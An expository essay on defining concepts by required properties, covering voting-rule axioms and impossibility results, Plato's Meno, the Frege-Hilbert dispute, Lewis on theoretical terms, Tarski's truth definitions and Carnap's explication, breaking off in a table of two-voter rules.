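# Defining Unsolved Concepts by the Properties They Must Have: Desiderata, Axioms and Impossibility Results

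## Defining something by the properties it must have

A criterion-first definition states the requirements a thing must meet, before anyone has an example of it, whereas an explicit definition states what the thing is. The average of a list of numbers, for example, is explicitly defined as their sum divided by how many there are. Doing that calculation produces an average, so the question of whether averages exist never comes up. By contrast, people can agree that a fair voting rule should treat every voter alike and should not favour one candidate over another, long before they agree on a rule. They can write down those requirements and then look for a rule that meets them.

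Set theory has a compact example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) works through. Mathematicians want ordered pairs, in which ⟨3, 5⟩ differs from ⟨5, 3⟩. A plain set has no order, so {3, 5} and {5, 3} are the same set. What mathematicians need from a pair fits on one line:

⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ if and only if x = u and y = v.

That line is a criterion, a single exact test that decides whether a candidate qualifies. It doesn't specify what a pair is made of. The usual definition lets ⟨x, y⟩ be the set {{x}, {x, y}}. Then ⟨3, 5⟩ is {{3}, {3, 5}} and ⟨5, 3⟩ is {{5}, {3, 5}}, which are different sets, and a short proof covers all other cases. An explicit example like this, together with a proof that it meets the conditions, is a construction. This construction makes x a member of a member of the pair, which nobody ever meant by "pair", and {{y}, {x, y}} passes the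 same test. Mathematicians don't mind either fact because they only use the property stated in the criterion.

Defining "the" thing that meets a condition takes more than defining "a" thing that meets it. In classical logic, anyone who introduces a name this way must first prove that exactly one thing satisfies the condition. "The prime number between 10 and 12" meets this requirement and names 11. "The prime number between 10 and 14" fails because 11 and 13 both qualify, and "the prime number between 24 and 28" fails because there isn't one.

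Philosophers have an older label, "implicit definition", for definitions that work through conditions. It covers at least two different kinds, which *What are Implicit Definitions?* (Giovannini and Schiemer, 2019) distinguishes. In the first kind, every word in the defining sentences except the new one already has a meaning, and the sentences settle what the new one refers to. The axioms for the real numbers define "less than or equal to" this way because, given addition and multiplication, x ≤ y can only mean that adding some square to x gives y. In the second kind, none of the basic words has a meaning before the axioms are given. The mathematician David Hilbert treated geometry this way. He told the logician Gottlob Frege that his "points" could be any system of things, such as "love, law, chimney sweep", provided the axioms held of them.

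A criterion-first definition of a voting rule is closer to the case of "less than or equal to", because "voter", "ballot" and "option" keep their ordinary meanings and only the rule is unknown. But nobody knows at the outset whether one rule, several or none will satisfy the conditions.

### Two voters, two options, 81 rules

We can work out the smallest interesting case by hand. Two people must choose between options a and b, and each votes for one. The four possible pairs of ballots are aa (both vote for a), ab (the first votes for a and the second for b), ba (the reverse), and bb (both vote for b). A rule assigns each pair one of three outcomes: a wins, b wins, or a and b tie.

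The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that a rule in this sense is a mapping from votes to decisions, not a set of instructions. Two procedures that always give the same results are therefore the same rule. Each of the four ballot pairs can have any of three outcomes, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rules. Most of them are silly, such as the one that declares b the winner when both people vote for a, and a the winner otherwise.

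Suppose one of the two voters says that it shouldn't matter which of them is which. An informal wish like this is a desideratum (plural desiderata), and an exact statement of it is an axiom. The word "condition" can mean either. Here the axiom is anonymity, which requires the outcome to stay the same if the two voters trade ballots. Trading ballots leaves aa and bb unchanged but turns ab into ba, so ab and ba must have the same outcome. That leaves three free choices, for aa, bb and the split vote, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules satisfy anonymity.

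They also want the rule to treat the options equally. Under neutrality, if both voters switch to the other option, the outcome switches too, and a tie stays a tie. Switching turns aa into bb and ab into ba. The outcomes for aa and ab therefore determine the other two, so 3 × 3 = 9 rules are neutral.

Finally, unanimity requires that if both people want the same thing, they get it. This fixes a as the outcome for aa and b as the outcome for bb. The outcomes for ab and ba remain open, which again makes 3 × 3 = 9 rules, though not the same nine as before.

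Anonymity requires ab and ba to have the same outcome, while neutrality requires them to have opposite outcomes. Only a tie is its own opposite, so a split vote must end in a tie. The outcome for aa is still open, and it determines the outcome for bb, so three rules satisfy both conditions: one gives the voters what they agree on, one gives them the opposite, and one always declares a tie. *What's in an axiom?* (Endriss and Schmidtlein, 2025) reports the same counts of 81, 27, 9 and 3 in a case study of this two-voter setting. Adding unanimity rules out two of the three rules, leaving only majority rule.

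| Conditions | Ballot pairs still open | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| None | aa, ab, ba, bb | 81 |
| Anonymity | aa, bb, and one shared choice for ab and ba | 27 |
| Neutrality | aa, ab | 9 |
| Unanimity | ab, ba | 9 |
| Anonymity and neutrality | aa | 3 |
| Anonymity and unanimity | one shared choice for ab and ba | 3 |
| Neutrality and unanimity | ab | 3 |
| All three | none | 1 |
| Anonymity and neutrality, with ties forbidden | no consistent choice | 0 |

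A list of conditions is satisfiable if at least one possible thing meets all of them. This list is satisfiable because majority rule meets every condition on it. A characterization theorem is a proof that exactly one thing, or one family of things, meets every condition. The count above is a very small example of such a proof.

The table also shows that the three conditions are independent. A condition is independent if something meets all the others but fails it. Without anonymity, two dictatorships would qualify, one for each voter, in which that voter's ballot always decides. Without neutrality, either option could be the default, with the other adopted only if both voters vote for it. Without unanimity, the permanent tie would qualify, and so would the rule that picks the option both voters voted against.

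The last row of the table adds a natural requirement, that the rule always produce a decision. If ties are forbidden, each of the four ballot pairs has two possible outcomes, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules. Endriss and Schmidtlein count eight of these as anonymous and four as neutral. None is both, because an anonymous and neutral rule must declare a tie when the two voters disagree. This result is an impossibility theorem, a proof that nothing can meet every condition on a list. It holds even without requiring unanimity. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, give the same example of two opposed voters as their reason for allowing ties.

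One way out is to weaken a condition, which means replacing it with one that rules out less. For example, the two people could forbid ties only when their ballots agree, and majority rule would then qualify again.

In larger groups, majority rule never ties if the number of voters is odd and nobody abstains, but any even number of voters can split equally, so the conflict returns. Three voters can cast eight combinations of ballots, which allows 6,561 possible rules. Anonymity, neutrality and unanimity together leave three of them: majority rule, a rule that declares a tie whenever anyone dissents, and a perverse rule under which the lone dissenter wins. Horan and colleagues call a set of conditions "too strong" if no rule meets it, "too weak" if it admits unwanted rules, and "just right" if it picks out exactly the intended rule. By that standard, the list that was just right for two voters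 is too weak for three.

*A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952) uses a stronger condition that works for a group of any size. This condition, positive responsiveness, requires that if an option is winning or tied and a voter switches to it, it must then win outright. Suppose the ballots are abb and one supporter of b switches to a. The tie-on-dissent rule fails because it gives a tie both before and after the switch. The dissenter's rule does worse, because a wins before the switch and loses after it. May proved that only majority rule satisfies positive responsiveness, anonymity and neutrality together. *A tour of social choice theory* (Manning, 2025) uses a milder version that doesn't require a switch to break a tie, so it must also require that the rule produce as few ties as possible.

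Nobody could have found May's result by listing every possible voting rule, because there are about 1.85 quadrillion rules for five voters, and the number for ten voters has 489 digits.

### Three questions to ask of any list

Until the middle of the twentieth century, people who studied voting mostly started with particular procedures and worked out what properties they had. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda did this in the eighteenth century, and Charles Dodgson (better known as Lewis Carroll) did it in the nineteenth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the economist Kenneth Arrow took a new approach by starting with the properties and asking which procedures have them. Manning describes both approaches as natural.

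The two approaches carry different risks, though. Someone who starts from a procedure may discover that it has properties they don't want, but they at least have a procedure. If they start from a list of properties instead, it may be impossible for anything to have them all, and they may not find that out for years.

The first question about a list of required properties is whether anything satisfies it. A single construction is enough to show that something does, but a proof that nothing does has to cover every candidate, including those nobody has thought of. When people have neither a construction nor an impossibility proof, they are trying to define a word by a list that may not describe anything.

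Even if something meets the conditions, it may not be the only thing that does. This can be harmless, as it is with ordered pairs, where any construction will do. It matters more when the candidates differ in ways people care about. With two voters, for example, making either one the dictator satisfies neutrality and unanimity, but the voters will care which one is chosen.

A definition of this kind is adequate if the thing that meets the conditions is what people wanted. A proof alone cannot settle that, because what people wanted is an informal idea. The two-voter example gives some cause for doubt. Its conditions are mild and exactly one rule meets them, but that rule reaches a decision only when the two people already agree. Two flatmates who wanted a way to settle their disagreements would not get one. They could accept this as a fact about symmetrical disputes, or they could conclude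 that they had left something off the list, perhaps the option of tossing a coin. None of the 81 rules can represent a coin toss, because each gives a fixed outcome for each pair of ballots.

### "Axiom" as true and "axiom" as desirable

In logic and much of mathematics, an axiom is a statement that people take as true and reason from. In social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures, an axiom is a property that someone has argued a procedure ought to have. Endriss and Schmidtlein describe the first kind as "obviously true" and the second as "obviously desirable", and add that in both fields the argument for an axiom has to come from outside the formal system. People use mathematics to work out what follows from the axioms only after they have settled on them.

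Criterion-first definitions use the desirable sense, so disagreements about which properties to require are about values. Arrow called his own conditions "value judgments", and a person who rejects neutrality is not making an error of fact. Juries deliberately reject it when they presume innocence and require more votes to convict than to acquit, and a company deliberately rejects anonymity when it gives its larger shareholders more votes.

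Treating axioms as desiderata also changes what an impossibility result means. When a social choice theorist proves that no rule meets a set of axioms, every axiom may still be worth wanting, whereas a logician who derives a contradiction from a set of axioms has shown that at least one is false. Since no rule can meet all the social choice axioms, somebody has to decide what to give up.

According to the encyclopedia's entry on Arrow's theorem, his conditions do not implicitly define the object of study, as the axioms of geometry do. The 81 voting rules confirm this, since they include a dictatorship even though it fails anonymity. The conditions separate acceptable voting rules from the rest, and "acceptable" was the word that needed a definition.

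### Four cases

Voting rules are the oldest and most thoroughly explored of the four main cases. The best-known result about them is Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of ranking three or more options can meet a short list of mild-looking conditions. Risk scores estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as commit another crime, and the exact conditions for making them fair to two groups also conflict with one another. In logical induction, which concerns probabilities for mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted, researchers replaced a long list of desiderata with a single criterion and found an algorithm that meets it. Corrigibility, an AI system's cooperation with people who want to correct it or shut it down, also has a list of conditions, but nobody has yet found anything that meets them all.

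## Whether a word can mean something before anything answers to it

Anyone who starts from a list of conditions has a word before they have a thing for it to name. A puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, suggests that this shouldn't work. Socrates and Meno have failed to say what virtue is, and Socrates proposes that they keep looking. Meno asks how anyone can look for a thing without knowing what it is. He also asks, if they did find it, "how will you ever know that this is the thing"?

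Socrates turns Meno's challenge into a dilemma: people who know a thing have no need to look for it, and people who don't know it can't begin looking. His version leaves out Meno's harder question of how someone would recognise the answer.

Socrates' solution is that the soul is immortal and knew everything before birth, so learning is remembering. To demonstrate, he questions an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry. He draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, but that gives an area of sixteen. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he doesn't know. Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy agrees that a square built on that line has an area of eight.

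We can accept the geometry without the theory of the soul. When the boy gave up four and three, he didn't have the answer, but he could test any guess by checking whether the side multiplied by itself made eight. The side is about 2.83 feet long, and no fraction gives its length exactly, so he could have found that any fraction he guessed was wrong. Gail Fine's *The Possibility of Inquiry* takes something like this to be Plato's real answer, according to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On her reading, an inquirer needs some true beliefs about the matter, such as that a square has four equal sides, but doesn't need knowledge.

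Virtue is a harder case because Socrates and Meno have nothing like "eight square feet" to check their answers against. They have no definition of virtue, so they reason from what they're willing to assume. Virtue is good, and good things benefit people. Health and wealth benefit people only when used rightly, and wisdom guides right use, so virtue must be at least partly wisdom. If it's wisdom, people can teach it, but then it ought to have teachers, and Socrates has never found one. But someone who is unsure what virtue is may be just as unsure what right use is.

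### Hilbert's scaffolding and Frege's objections

The boy already understood "square" and "twice". Hilbert's approach to geometry requires even less prior understanding, since he treated axioms as a "scaffolding" of relations that any suitable objects may satisfy. Patricia Blanchette's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised 2024) gives two sample axioms: there are at least two points, and every point lies on at least two lines. The "points" could be two people, Ann and Ben, the "lines" could be a choir and a chess club, and "lies on" could mean "belongs to". If Ann and Ben each belong to both clubs, the two axioms are true. Nobody can then derive a contradiction from the axioms, because the same steps would produce a contradiction about Ann, Ben and their clubs.

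Hilbert did this for all of Euclidean geometry, using pairs of real numbers as points. This proved that the axioms of geometry are consistent if the theory of real numbers is. He went further in a letter to Frege in December 1899, writing that if axioms don't contradict one another, "they are true, and the things defined by the axioms exist" (quoted in Doherty, 2017, *Hilbert on Consistency as a Guide to Mathematical Reality*).

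This sounds like the completeness theorem that Kurt Gödel proved thirty years later. If first-order axioms, which generalise about objects but not about sets of objects, are consistent, then some interpretation makes them all true. Doherty argues against reading the theorem back into the letter, because Hilbert did not yet have the exact notion of proof that it needs. Dean (2020), in *On consistency and existence in mathematics*, uses later logic to argue that Frege was right that proving consistency is as difficult as it can be, and that Hilbert was right that getting from consistency to existence is then as easy as it can be.

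Frege set out his objections in *On the Foundations of Geometry*, which appeared in German in 1903 and in English in 1960. He compared Hilbert's axioms to a system of equations with several unknowns and asked how anyone knew that the system had a solution, or that it had only one. He also asked whether his watch was a point. Hilbert's first axiom is that two points always determine a straight line. To apply it to the watch, Frege would already need another point, and he would need to know what a straight line is and what "determine" means.

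He then offered a parody that defines gods by two axioms. The first is that every god is omnipotent, and the second is that there is at least one god. If this were a legitimate definition, it would prove that God exists. Frege argued that only the first axiom gives a property that a thing must have to count as a god. The second is a claim about the concept of a god, namely that something falls under it, so it can't be one of the properties that define a god.

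Frege had a separate complaint about consistency. Hilbert's number pairs show that the axioms are consistent when "point" means a pair of numbers, and Frege denied that this settles the matter when "point" means a point. The encyclopedia illustrates the complaint with an example that neither man used:

- Jones had a nightmare.
- Jones didn't have a dream.

Take the sentences "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones didn't have a dream". If "Jones" stands for the number 7, "had a nightmare" for "is prime", and "had a dream" for "is greater than 12", they mean that 7 is prime and that 7 isn't greater than 12. Both are true, so the pair is consistent in form. But a nightmare is a disturbing dream. Substituting that definition turns the first sentence into "Jones had a disturbing dream", and no reinterpretation can make both sentences true.

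Hilbert could repair this by adding a third sentence, "Every nightmare is a dream". The interpretation with numbers then fails, since 7 is prime but not greater than 12, as does every other interpretation. Part of a word's meaning can therefore become part of the form if someone writes it down. But they first have to notice that it's missing, and the proof of consistency didn't show that.

Scholars disagree about whether this is what Frege had in mind. On one reading he misunderstood what Hilbert's method proves, and he never produced a hidden contradiction in Hilbert's geometry. Logicians now use "consistency" in roughly Hilbert's sense, although Blanchette says in the encyclopedia that they have avoided Frege's objections rather than answered them.

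An example that has every property on a list, with the words used in their intended meaning, should convince both Frege and Hilbert that the list is consistent. Majority rule for two voters is anonymous, neutral and unanimous, and "voter" has its ordinary meaning in all three conditions. Frege held that truths can't contradict each other, so since all three conditions are true of majority rule, they must be consistent. His worry would remain if the only example were a system of numbers with the same structure.

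### Lewis's definition by role

In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), the philosopher David Lewis defines new words using words we already understand. In one of his examples, a theory about hormones, biologists suppose that certain cells secrete a substance of unknown composition that controls the rate of certain reactions. They already understand "cell", "secrete" and "reaction", and only the name of the substance is new. Replacing that name with a blank leaves a description of the substance's role, and a chemist can later ask what fills it.

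Write T[x] for "x fills the role". When a theory introduces one new term, t, Lewis's definition amounts to this:

t = the x such that, for every y, T[y] if and only if y = x.

That is, t names the one and only thing that fills the role. Theories often introduce several terms at once, and the general formula handles them together:

t₁ = the y₁ for which there are y₂, …, yₙ such that, for all x₁, …, xₙ, T[x₁, …, xₙ] if and only if x₁ = y₁, …, xₙ = yₙ.

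In words, t₁ names the first member of the only sequence of things that jointly fills all the roles, t₂ names the second member, and so on. This is Frege's system of equations again, except that we already know what most of the words in it mean. For Lewis, the terms name something only if the system has exactly one solution.

The definition is correct whether or not anything fills the role. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, building on work by Frank Ramsey, had already split a theory into a claim that something fills the role and a statement linking the new terms to whatever does. Lewis changed the statement but kept it separate from the claim. This separation solves the problem in Frege's example of the gods, because "there is at least one god" becomes part of the claim, which can be false while the definition remains correct.

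Two episodes in astronomy show how a word can mean something before anyone knows whether anything answers to it. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its predicted path, and in 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. That September, Johann Galle found Neptune from Berlin, within one degree of the calculated position. Mercury's orbit also posed a problem. The point of the orbit closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century (roughly an eightieth of a degree) more than the known planets can explain. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed a planet, or a group of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers called the planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the whole excess without it.

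Lewis holds that a term names nothing when nothing fills its role. His example is phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, and "Vulcan" is a similar case. But he insists that such terms still have a sense, as much as "Santa Claus" does. For him, a name's sense is a matter of what it would name in each possible situation. "Vulcan" would name a planet in any situation where exactly one planet inside Mercury's orbit caused the excess. This fits what the astronomers did. They knew where to point their telescopes and what would count as success, and eventually they could say that there was no such planet. They understood "the planet that disturbs Mercury" as well as anyone had understood "the planet that disturbs Uranus" before Galle looked.

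When several things fill a role, Lewis again says that the term names nothing. If a gland turned out to secrete two substances that each did everything the theory described, Carnap's approach would let the hormone's name stand for one of them without settling which. Lewis objects that this choice would be arbitrary. As a test, he proposes asking whether people who discovered the second substance would call the theory false, as he expects, or true. He admits that they might not know what to say.

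Lewis's rule suits names better than lists of requirements. A list may need only something that meets it, even if other things meet it too, as with ordered pairs. Lewis also points out that a stronger theory is less likely to be satisfied by several things but more likely to be satisfied by nothing, and this trade-off applies to lists of any kind.

Sometimes a thing only nearly fills a role, as Neptune did. Le Verrier calculated an orbit about 36 times as far from the Sun as Earth's, but Neptune's is about 30 times as far. If the calculated orbit was part of the role, nothing filled it. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce argued in 1847 that Galle had found a different planet by a happy accident, but most astronomers still gave Le Verrier the credit. Lewis's account allows this, because he says a term may name whatever comes nearest to filling its role, if it comes near enough. One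 way to do this is to treat a slightly weaker theory as the definition (here, a planet beyond Uranus whose pull explains Uranus's irregular motion) and everything else as further claims about the planet.

He doesn't say how near is near enough. He also leaves open whether a term changes its meaning each time scientists revise the theory. If it keeps its original meaning, they need near-fillers, since even a small correction means nothing exactly fits the original description.

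### Using a concept before there is an example

Put together, these cases support an argument that people can use a concept they don't yet know how to construct:

1. People can use a concept in an inquiry if they can test candidates against it and work out what would follow if something fell under it.
2. A list of conditions in words they already understand allows them to do both.
3. They can understand such a list without having an example of anything that meets it, or knowing whether anything does.
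4. So they can use the concept before they have an example, and even if they never get one.

Vulcan is good evidence for the third premise, and the boy's rejected guesses support the second. The first is more open to dispute because it requires so little. The philosophers Bob Hale and Crispin Wright require more when someone defines a word by declaring a sentence true. Waxman (2022), in *Rescuing Implicit Definition from Abstractionism*, sets out their five conditions. Among other things, the sentence must be consistent and not "arrogant". A sentence is arrogant if its truth depends on something for which the speaker needs independent support but has none.

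It would be arrogant to declare that Vulcan orbits the Sun without evidence from astronomy, but not to say that "Vulcan" names whatever uniquely fills a certain role, since that doesn't commit anyone to the existence of a planet. The first premise therefore looks safe as long as people reason hypothetically, without assuming that the thing exists. Waxman defends a bolder claim about mathematics. He argues that if Hale and Wright are right about the definitions they favour, mathematicians can equally well define "number" by laying down the axioms of arithmetic.

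The second premise depends on words that people already understand. Lewis means ordinary understanding, which doesn't require being able to analyse a word. Most people understand "fair" in this sense, yet two of them can accept the condition that a voting rule be fair and then disagree about whether a particular rule meets it, because they have no agreed test for fairness. The usual remedy is to replace the unclear word with a condition that can be checked, as anonymity replaces "treats voters alike" with the requirement that the result stay the same when voters trade ballots. That isn't always possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* points out that formal accounts of such terms assume a theory with stated axioms, while some sciences have theoretical terms and no satisfactory axioms. Scientists in those fields evidently manage to use these terms,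 but Lewis's formula can't explain how, since it needs a written theory.

Incomplete lists cause more trouble, and they bring back Meno's question about recognising the answer. The boy's test was complete, because any line whose square had an area of eight was what Socrates had asked for. The list of requirements for a good voting rule is incomplete. With three voters, a rule under which a lone dissenter wins meets every requirement on the list, but nobody would accept it, so people must have had more in mind than they wrote down. They can recognise this wrong answer because their concept is different from the list, but that also means something could pass every written test and still not be what they were looking for. The same doubt applies to the axioms that logicians have proposed for computability, because people already had an idea of what it is to follow a mechanical procedure. The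 argument still works for the concept that the list defines, though that may not be the concept people started with.

The role may also be one that nothing could fill. There could have been a planet like Vulcan, but there could not have been an anonymous, neutral rule for two voters that never declares a tie. If the sense of a name is just what it names in each possible situation, a name for this rule and a name for the largest prime number have the same sense, since neither names anything in any situation. Yet people understand the two differently, and they need different proofs to show that each is empty. Lewis can avoid this problem because he commits himself to this account of sense only for names that don't break down into parts. The description of the impossible rule has parts, including "anonymous", "neutral" and "never declares a tie", and people understand each of them.

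Impossible lists are a bigger problem for the first premise, which relies on working out what would follow if something fell under the concept. If Vulcan existed, it would sometimes cross the face of the Sun, and astronomers could watch for that. In ordinary logic, though, every conclusion follows from an impossible list. The rule that never ties would have to give a split vote two different winners, and from that contradiction anyone can derive that the rule always elects a and also that it never does. The contradiction is easy to spot with two voters, but with a longer list people may spend years deriving what look like discoveries about the thing they want. Anyone who works out the implications of "Theory X", Derek Parfit's name for a theory of population ethics he hadn't found, takes this risk.

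People who define a word by a list of conditions can use it meaningfully before they know whether anything meets the list, since nobody could prove the conditions impossible to meet together without understanding them. They can also use the list to ask whether anything meets it. But until they have an example or some other proof that the conditions are consistent, they can't treat their conclusions as informative about the thing itself. If nothing meets the list, Lewis suggests settling for whatever comes nearest, which requires them to decide which conditions matter most.

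## Collecting the desired properties and stating them exactly

Many conditions start as judgments about clear cases. For example, if both voters want option a, then a should win, and if snow is white, then the sentence "snow is white" is true. Someone listing the desired properties generalizes such judgments into requirements and rejects any proposed definition that violates them.

However, people's verdicts can depend on how the question is worded. In *The Semantic Conception of Truth* (1944), the Polish logician Alfred Tarski mentions a survey about the word "true". Only 15 percent of respondents agreed that the word meant "agreeing with reality" to them, but 90 percent accepted that "it is snowing" is true exactly when snow is falling. Tarski wasn't surprised. He thought that people without philosophical training might not understand the philosophical wording.

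Another way to find conditions is to look at what accepted examples have in common. Endriss and Schmidtlein observe that essentially every voting rule in common use is neutral, so neutrality is a natural requirement. But the examples people know may share a feature that other examples lack. Mathematicians are surest of the mathematical statements they have proved or adopted as axioms, and someone generalising from those might require every mathematical truth to be provable. But Tarski reports that in a very wide class of mathematical theories some true sentences have no proof.

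A third source of conditions is the argument that anyone who breaks one can be exploited. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap interpreted probabilities as fair betting quotients, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*. Suppose a woman thinks that rain tomorrow is 60 percent likely and that no rain is also 60 percent likely. On this interpretation, she considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for another that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather. This is a reason to require that the two probabilities add up to 1. The argument assumes that she'll accept any bet at her stated prices, but she could decline. The requirement is also weak, since someone who is 99 percent sure of snow in the Sahara tomorrow meets it by giving 1 percent to no snow.

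Some conditions come from practical limits. One of the seventeen desiderata that researchers collected for probabilities of unproved mathematical claims is that a computer can calculate them. Economists like axioms about observable data, although Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018) concede in *What Are Axiomatizations Good For?* that every workable model idealises. Nobody will ever record, for example, what a household buys when a car costs $10 and petrol costs $5,000 a gallon. Conditions like these risk building the limits of our measuring tools into the concept. If economists required well-being to show up in people's choices because they distrust questionnaires, they would be settling a question about well-being by what is easy to record. Practical needs can also make a list of conditions impossible to satisfy, as the two voters found when they insisted that every vote produce a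 decision.

### Tarski's two demands

Tarski's work on truth is a good model of how to turn such raw material into an exact test. He wanted to "catch hold of the actual meaning of an old notion", and he started from Aristotle's remark that people speak truly when they say that what is so is so, and that what isn't so isn't. He thought this was roughly right but too imprecise to check a definition against. So before defining truth, he required that the definition be both formally correct and materially adequate.

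Formal correctness concerns the shape of the definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski’s Truth Definitions* explains, it must have the following form, or be provably equivalent to something that does:

For all x, x is true if and only if φ(x).

Here φ stands for a condition that doesn't contain the word "true". Tarski also wanted to keep out other words about meaning, such as "refers to", unless he had defined them first, because they lead to paradoxes of their own.

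Material adequacy requires the definition to pick out the right sentences. Tarski's example is that any acceptable definition must imply this:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

The left side contains a sentence's name, formed by putting the sentence in quotation marks, and the right side contains the sentence itself. The line looks trivial only because both halves are in English. If we replace the quoted sentence with the German "Schnee ist weiß", an English speaker can learn from the line what makes the German sentence true.

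The general pattern is

(T) X is true if and only if p,

where p stands for any sentence of the language and X for a name of that sentence. Tarski's test, which he called Convention T, is that a definition must imply every sentence of this form. Convention T is a criterion and doesn't itself define truth. For a language whose only sentences are "snow is white" and "grass is red", we can write a definition that passes:

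x is true if and only if either x is "snow is white" and snow is white, or x is "grass is red" and grass is red.

If x is "grass is red", the part about snow doesn't apply, and the definition implies that "grass is red" is true if and only if grass is red. The definition passes without specifying what colour grass is.

The second clause of Convention T, which Corcoran and Weber discuss in *Tarski's Convention T*, requires that we can also prove that every truth is a sentence. This ensures that any two definitions that satisfy the convention agree completely about what is true. Without the clause, we could add "or x is the planet Mars" to the definition above and still derive every sentence of form (T).

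Most languages have infinitely many sentences, so nobody can define truth case by case, and Tarski built the definition up from the parts of sentences. But the main part of "everything is white" is "x is white", which is neither true nor false until x stands for something. He therefore started with a broader relation, satisfaction, which holds between objects and formulas. Snow satisfies "x is white", and an object satisfies "x is white and x is cold" if it satisfies both halves. Similar rules cover the other ways of building longer formulas from shorter ones. Since a complete sentence has no unfilled x, either everything satisfies it or nothing does, and Tarski called it true if everything does.

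These rules explain satisfaction for one formula in terms of satisfaction for other formulas, so they don't have the explicit form that formal correctness requires. To get an explicit definition, logicians can use some set theory to prove that exactly one relation obeys all the rules, and then define satisfaction as that relation.

### Why a language can't define its own truth

Convention T looks undemanding, but in some languages nothing can meet it. The trouble comes from the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". If it's true, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Banning the word "this" won't help, as an example adapted from the philosopher W. V. Quine shows:

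"Is untrue after its own quotation" is untrue after its own quotation.

Writing the quoted phrase after its own quotation produces the same sentence, so the sentence refers to itself without using the word "this".

The same trick works in arithmetic. Every sentence ψ can have a code number, written ⟨ψ⟩, so a formula about numbers can also be read as a formula about sentences. The diagonal lemma guarantees that, for any formula φ(x), there is a sentence ψ such that basic arithmetic proves "ψ if and only if φ(⟨ψ⟩)". In effect, ψ attributes the property φ to itself.

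The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives a short proof that uses this lemma:

1. Suppose that a consistent theory with classical logic contains basic arithmetic and a formula True(x) that meets Convention T for the theory's own sentences. For every sentence ψ, the theory then proves "ψ if and only if True(⟨ψ⟩)".
2. Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "not True(x)". There is a sentence λ for which the theory proves "λ if and only if not True(⟨λ⟩)".
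3. Convention T covers every sentence, including λ, so the theory also proves "λ if and only if True(⟨λ⟩)".
4. Putting these together, the theory proves "True(⟨λ⟩) if and only if not True(⟨λ⟩)".
5. That is a contradiction, so the theory isn't consistent after all.

This is Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth. The proof doesn't depend on how True(x) is constructed, so a cleverer formula can't avoid the result.

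Tarski wasn't willing to change the ordinary laws of logic, so he gave up languages that contain their own truth predicate. He defined truth for an object language in a separate metalanguage. He found that this works if and only if the logic of the metalanguage is "essentially richer" than that of the object language. Defining truth for the metalanguage requires a still richer language, and so on. Logicians who want a single language with its own truth predicate have to restrict Convention T or alter the logic.

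Whether Convention T can be satisfied therefore depends on the language in which someone tries to satisfy it. People who find that their list is impossible to satisfy should examine both the conditions they wrote down and what they took for granted about the candidates. Tarski held that nobody can settle whether everyday English is consistent, because nobody has specified exactly which of its expressions are sentences or which sentences people may assert.

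### Carnap's four requirements

Convention T gives a definite yes or no. With a vaguer concept, a definition may have to break with some of the ways people use the word, and they need some means of judging whether the break is worth it. Carnap proposed one in 1950. He called the method explication, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of it as turning "a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". The inexact concept is the explicandum and its replacement is the explicatum. He asked four things of a replacement:

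- **Similarity:** it must be close enough to the old concept to take over the uses that matter.
- **Exactness:** it must be clear and precise where the old concept was vague.
- **Fruitfulness:** it must be useful in theories, above all for stating general laws.
- **Simplicity:** it should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Carnap's example was the common-sense concept of a fish, which once included whales. Biologists found it more useful to exclude them, so they gave up some similarity to the old concept for a more fruitful one. Carnap treated fruitfulness as a matter of degree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on Carnap, and used simplicity only to choose among candidates that already did well on the other criteria.

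Brun (2016) describes explication as re-engineering a concept for theoretical purposes, and distinguishes it from re-engineering for other purposes. The distinction matters in the whale case, because an official who licenses boats might sensibly keep grouping whales with fish without making a mistake about biology.

Because Carnap's requirements come in degrees, they are better for ranking candidates than for ruling them out. To prove an impossibility theorem about them, someone would first have to specify how much similarity is enough. The requirements also don't determine which candidate keeps the old word. Tarski said he wouldn't be hurt if a world congress voted to reserve "true" for a rival conception and call his own "frue".

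### One wish, several axioms

A clear property can have more than one exact statement. Anonymity, for instance, can require that the outcome stay the same however the voters reshuffle their ballots, or only when two voters swap. Both versions allow exactly the same voting rules, because any reshuffle can be done as a series of swaps.

Other rewordings change what the condition rules out. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that everyone should have the final say over some private matter, such as whether to paint their own bedroom white or pink. Endriss and Schmidtlein compare two ways of stating this. The weaker version requires that each person can block either outcome in at least one pair. A rule that let Ann choose the colour of Ben's walls, and Ben the colour of Ann's, would pass. The stronger version specifies each person's pair in advance, so it can give Ann the choice over her own bedroom.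 This difference is easy to miss when the axioms are written in symbols.

### Are the conditions independent?

Once the list is exact, we can check whether every condition on it does some work. The three conditions for two voters all do, since dropping any one of them lets in two rules besides majority rule:

| Rule | aa | ab | ba | bb | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | a | tie | tie | b | nothing |
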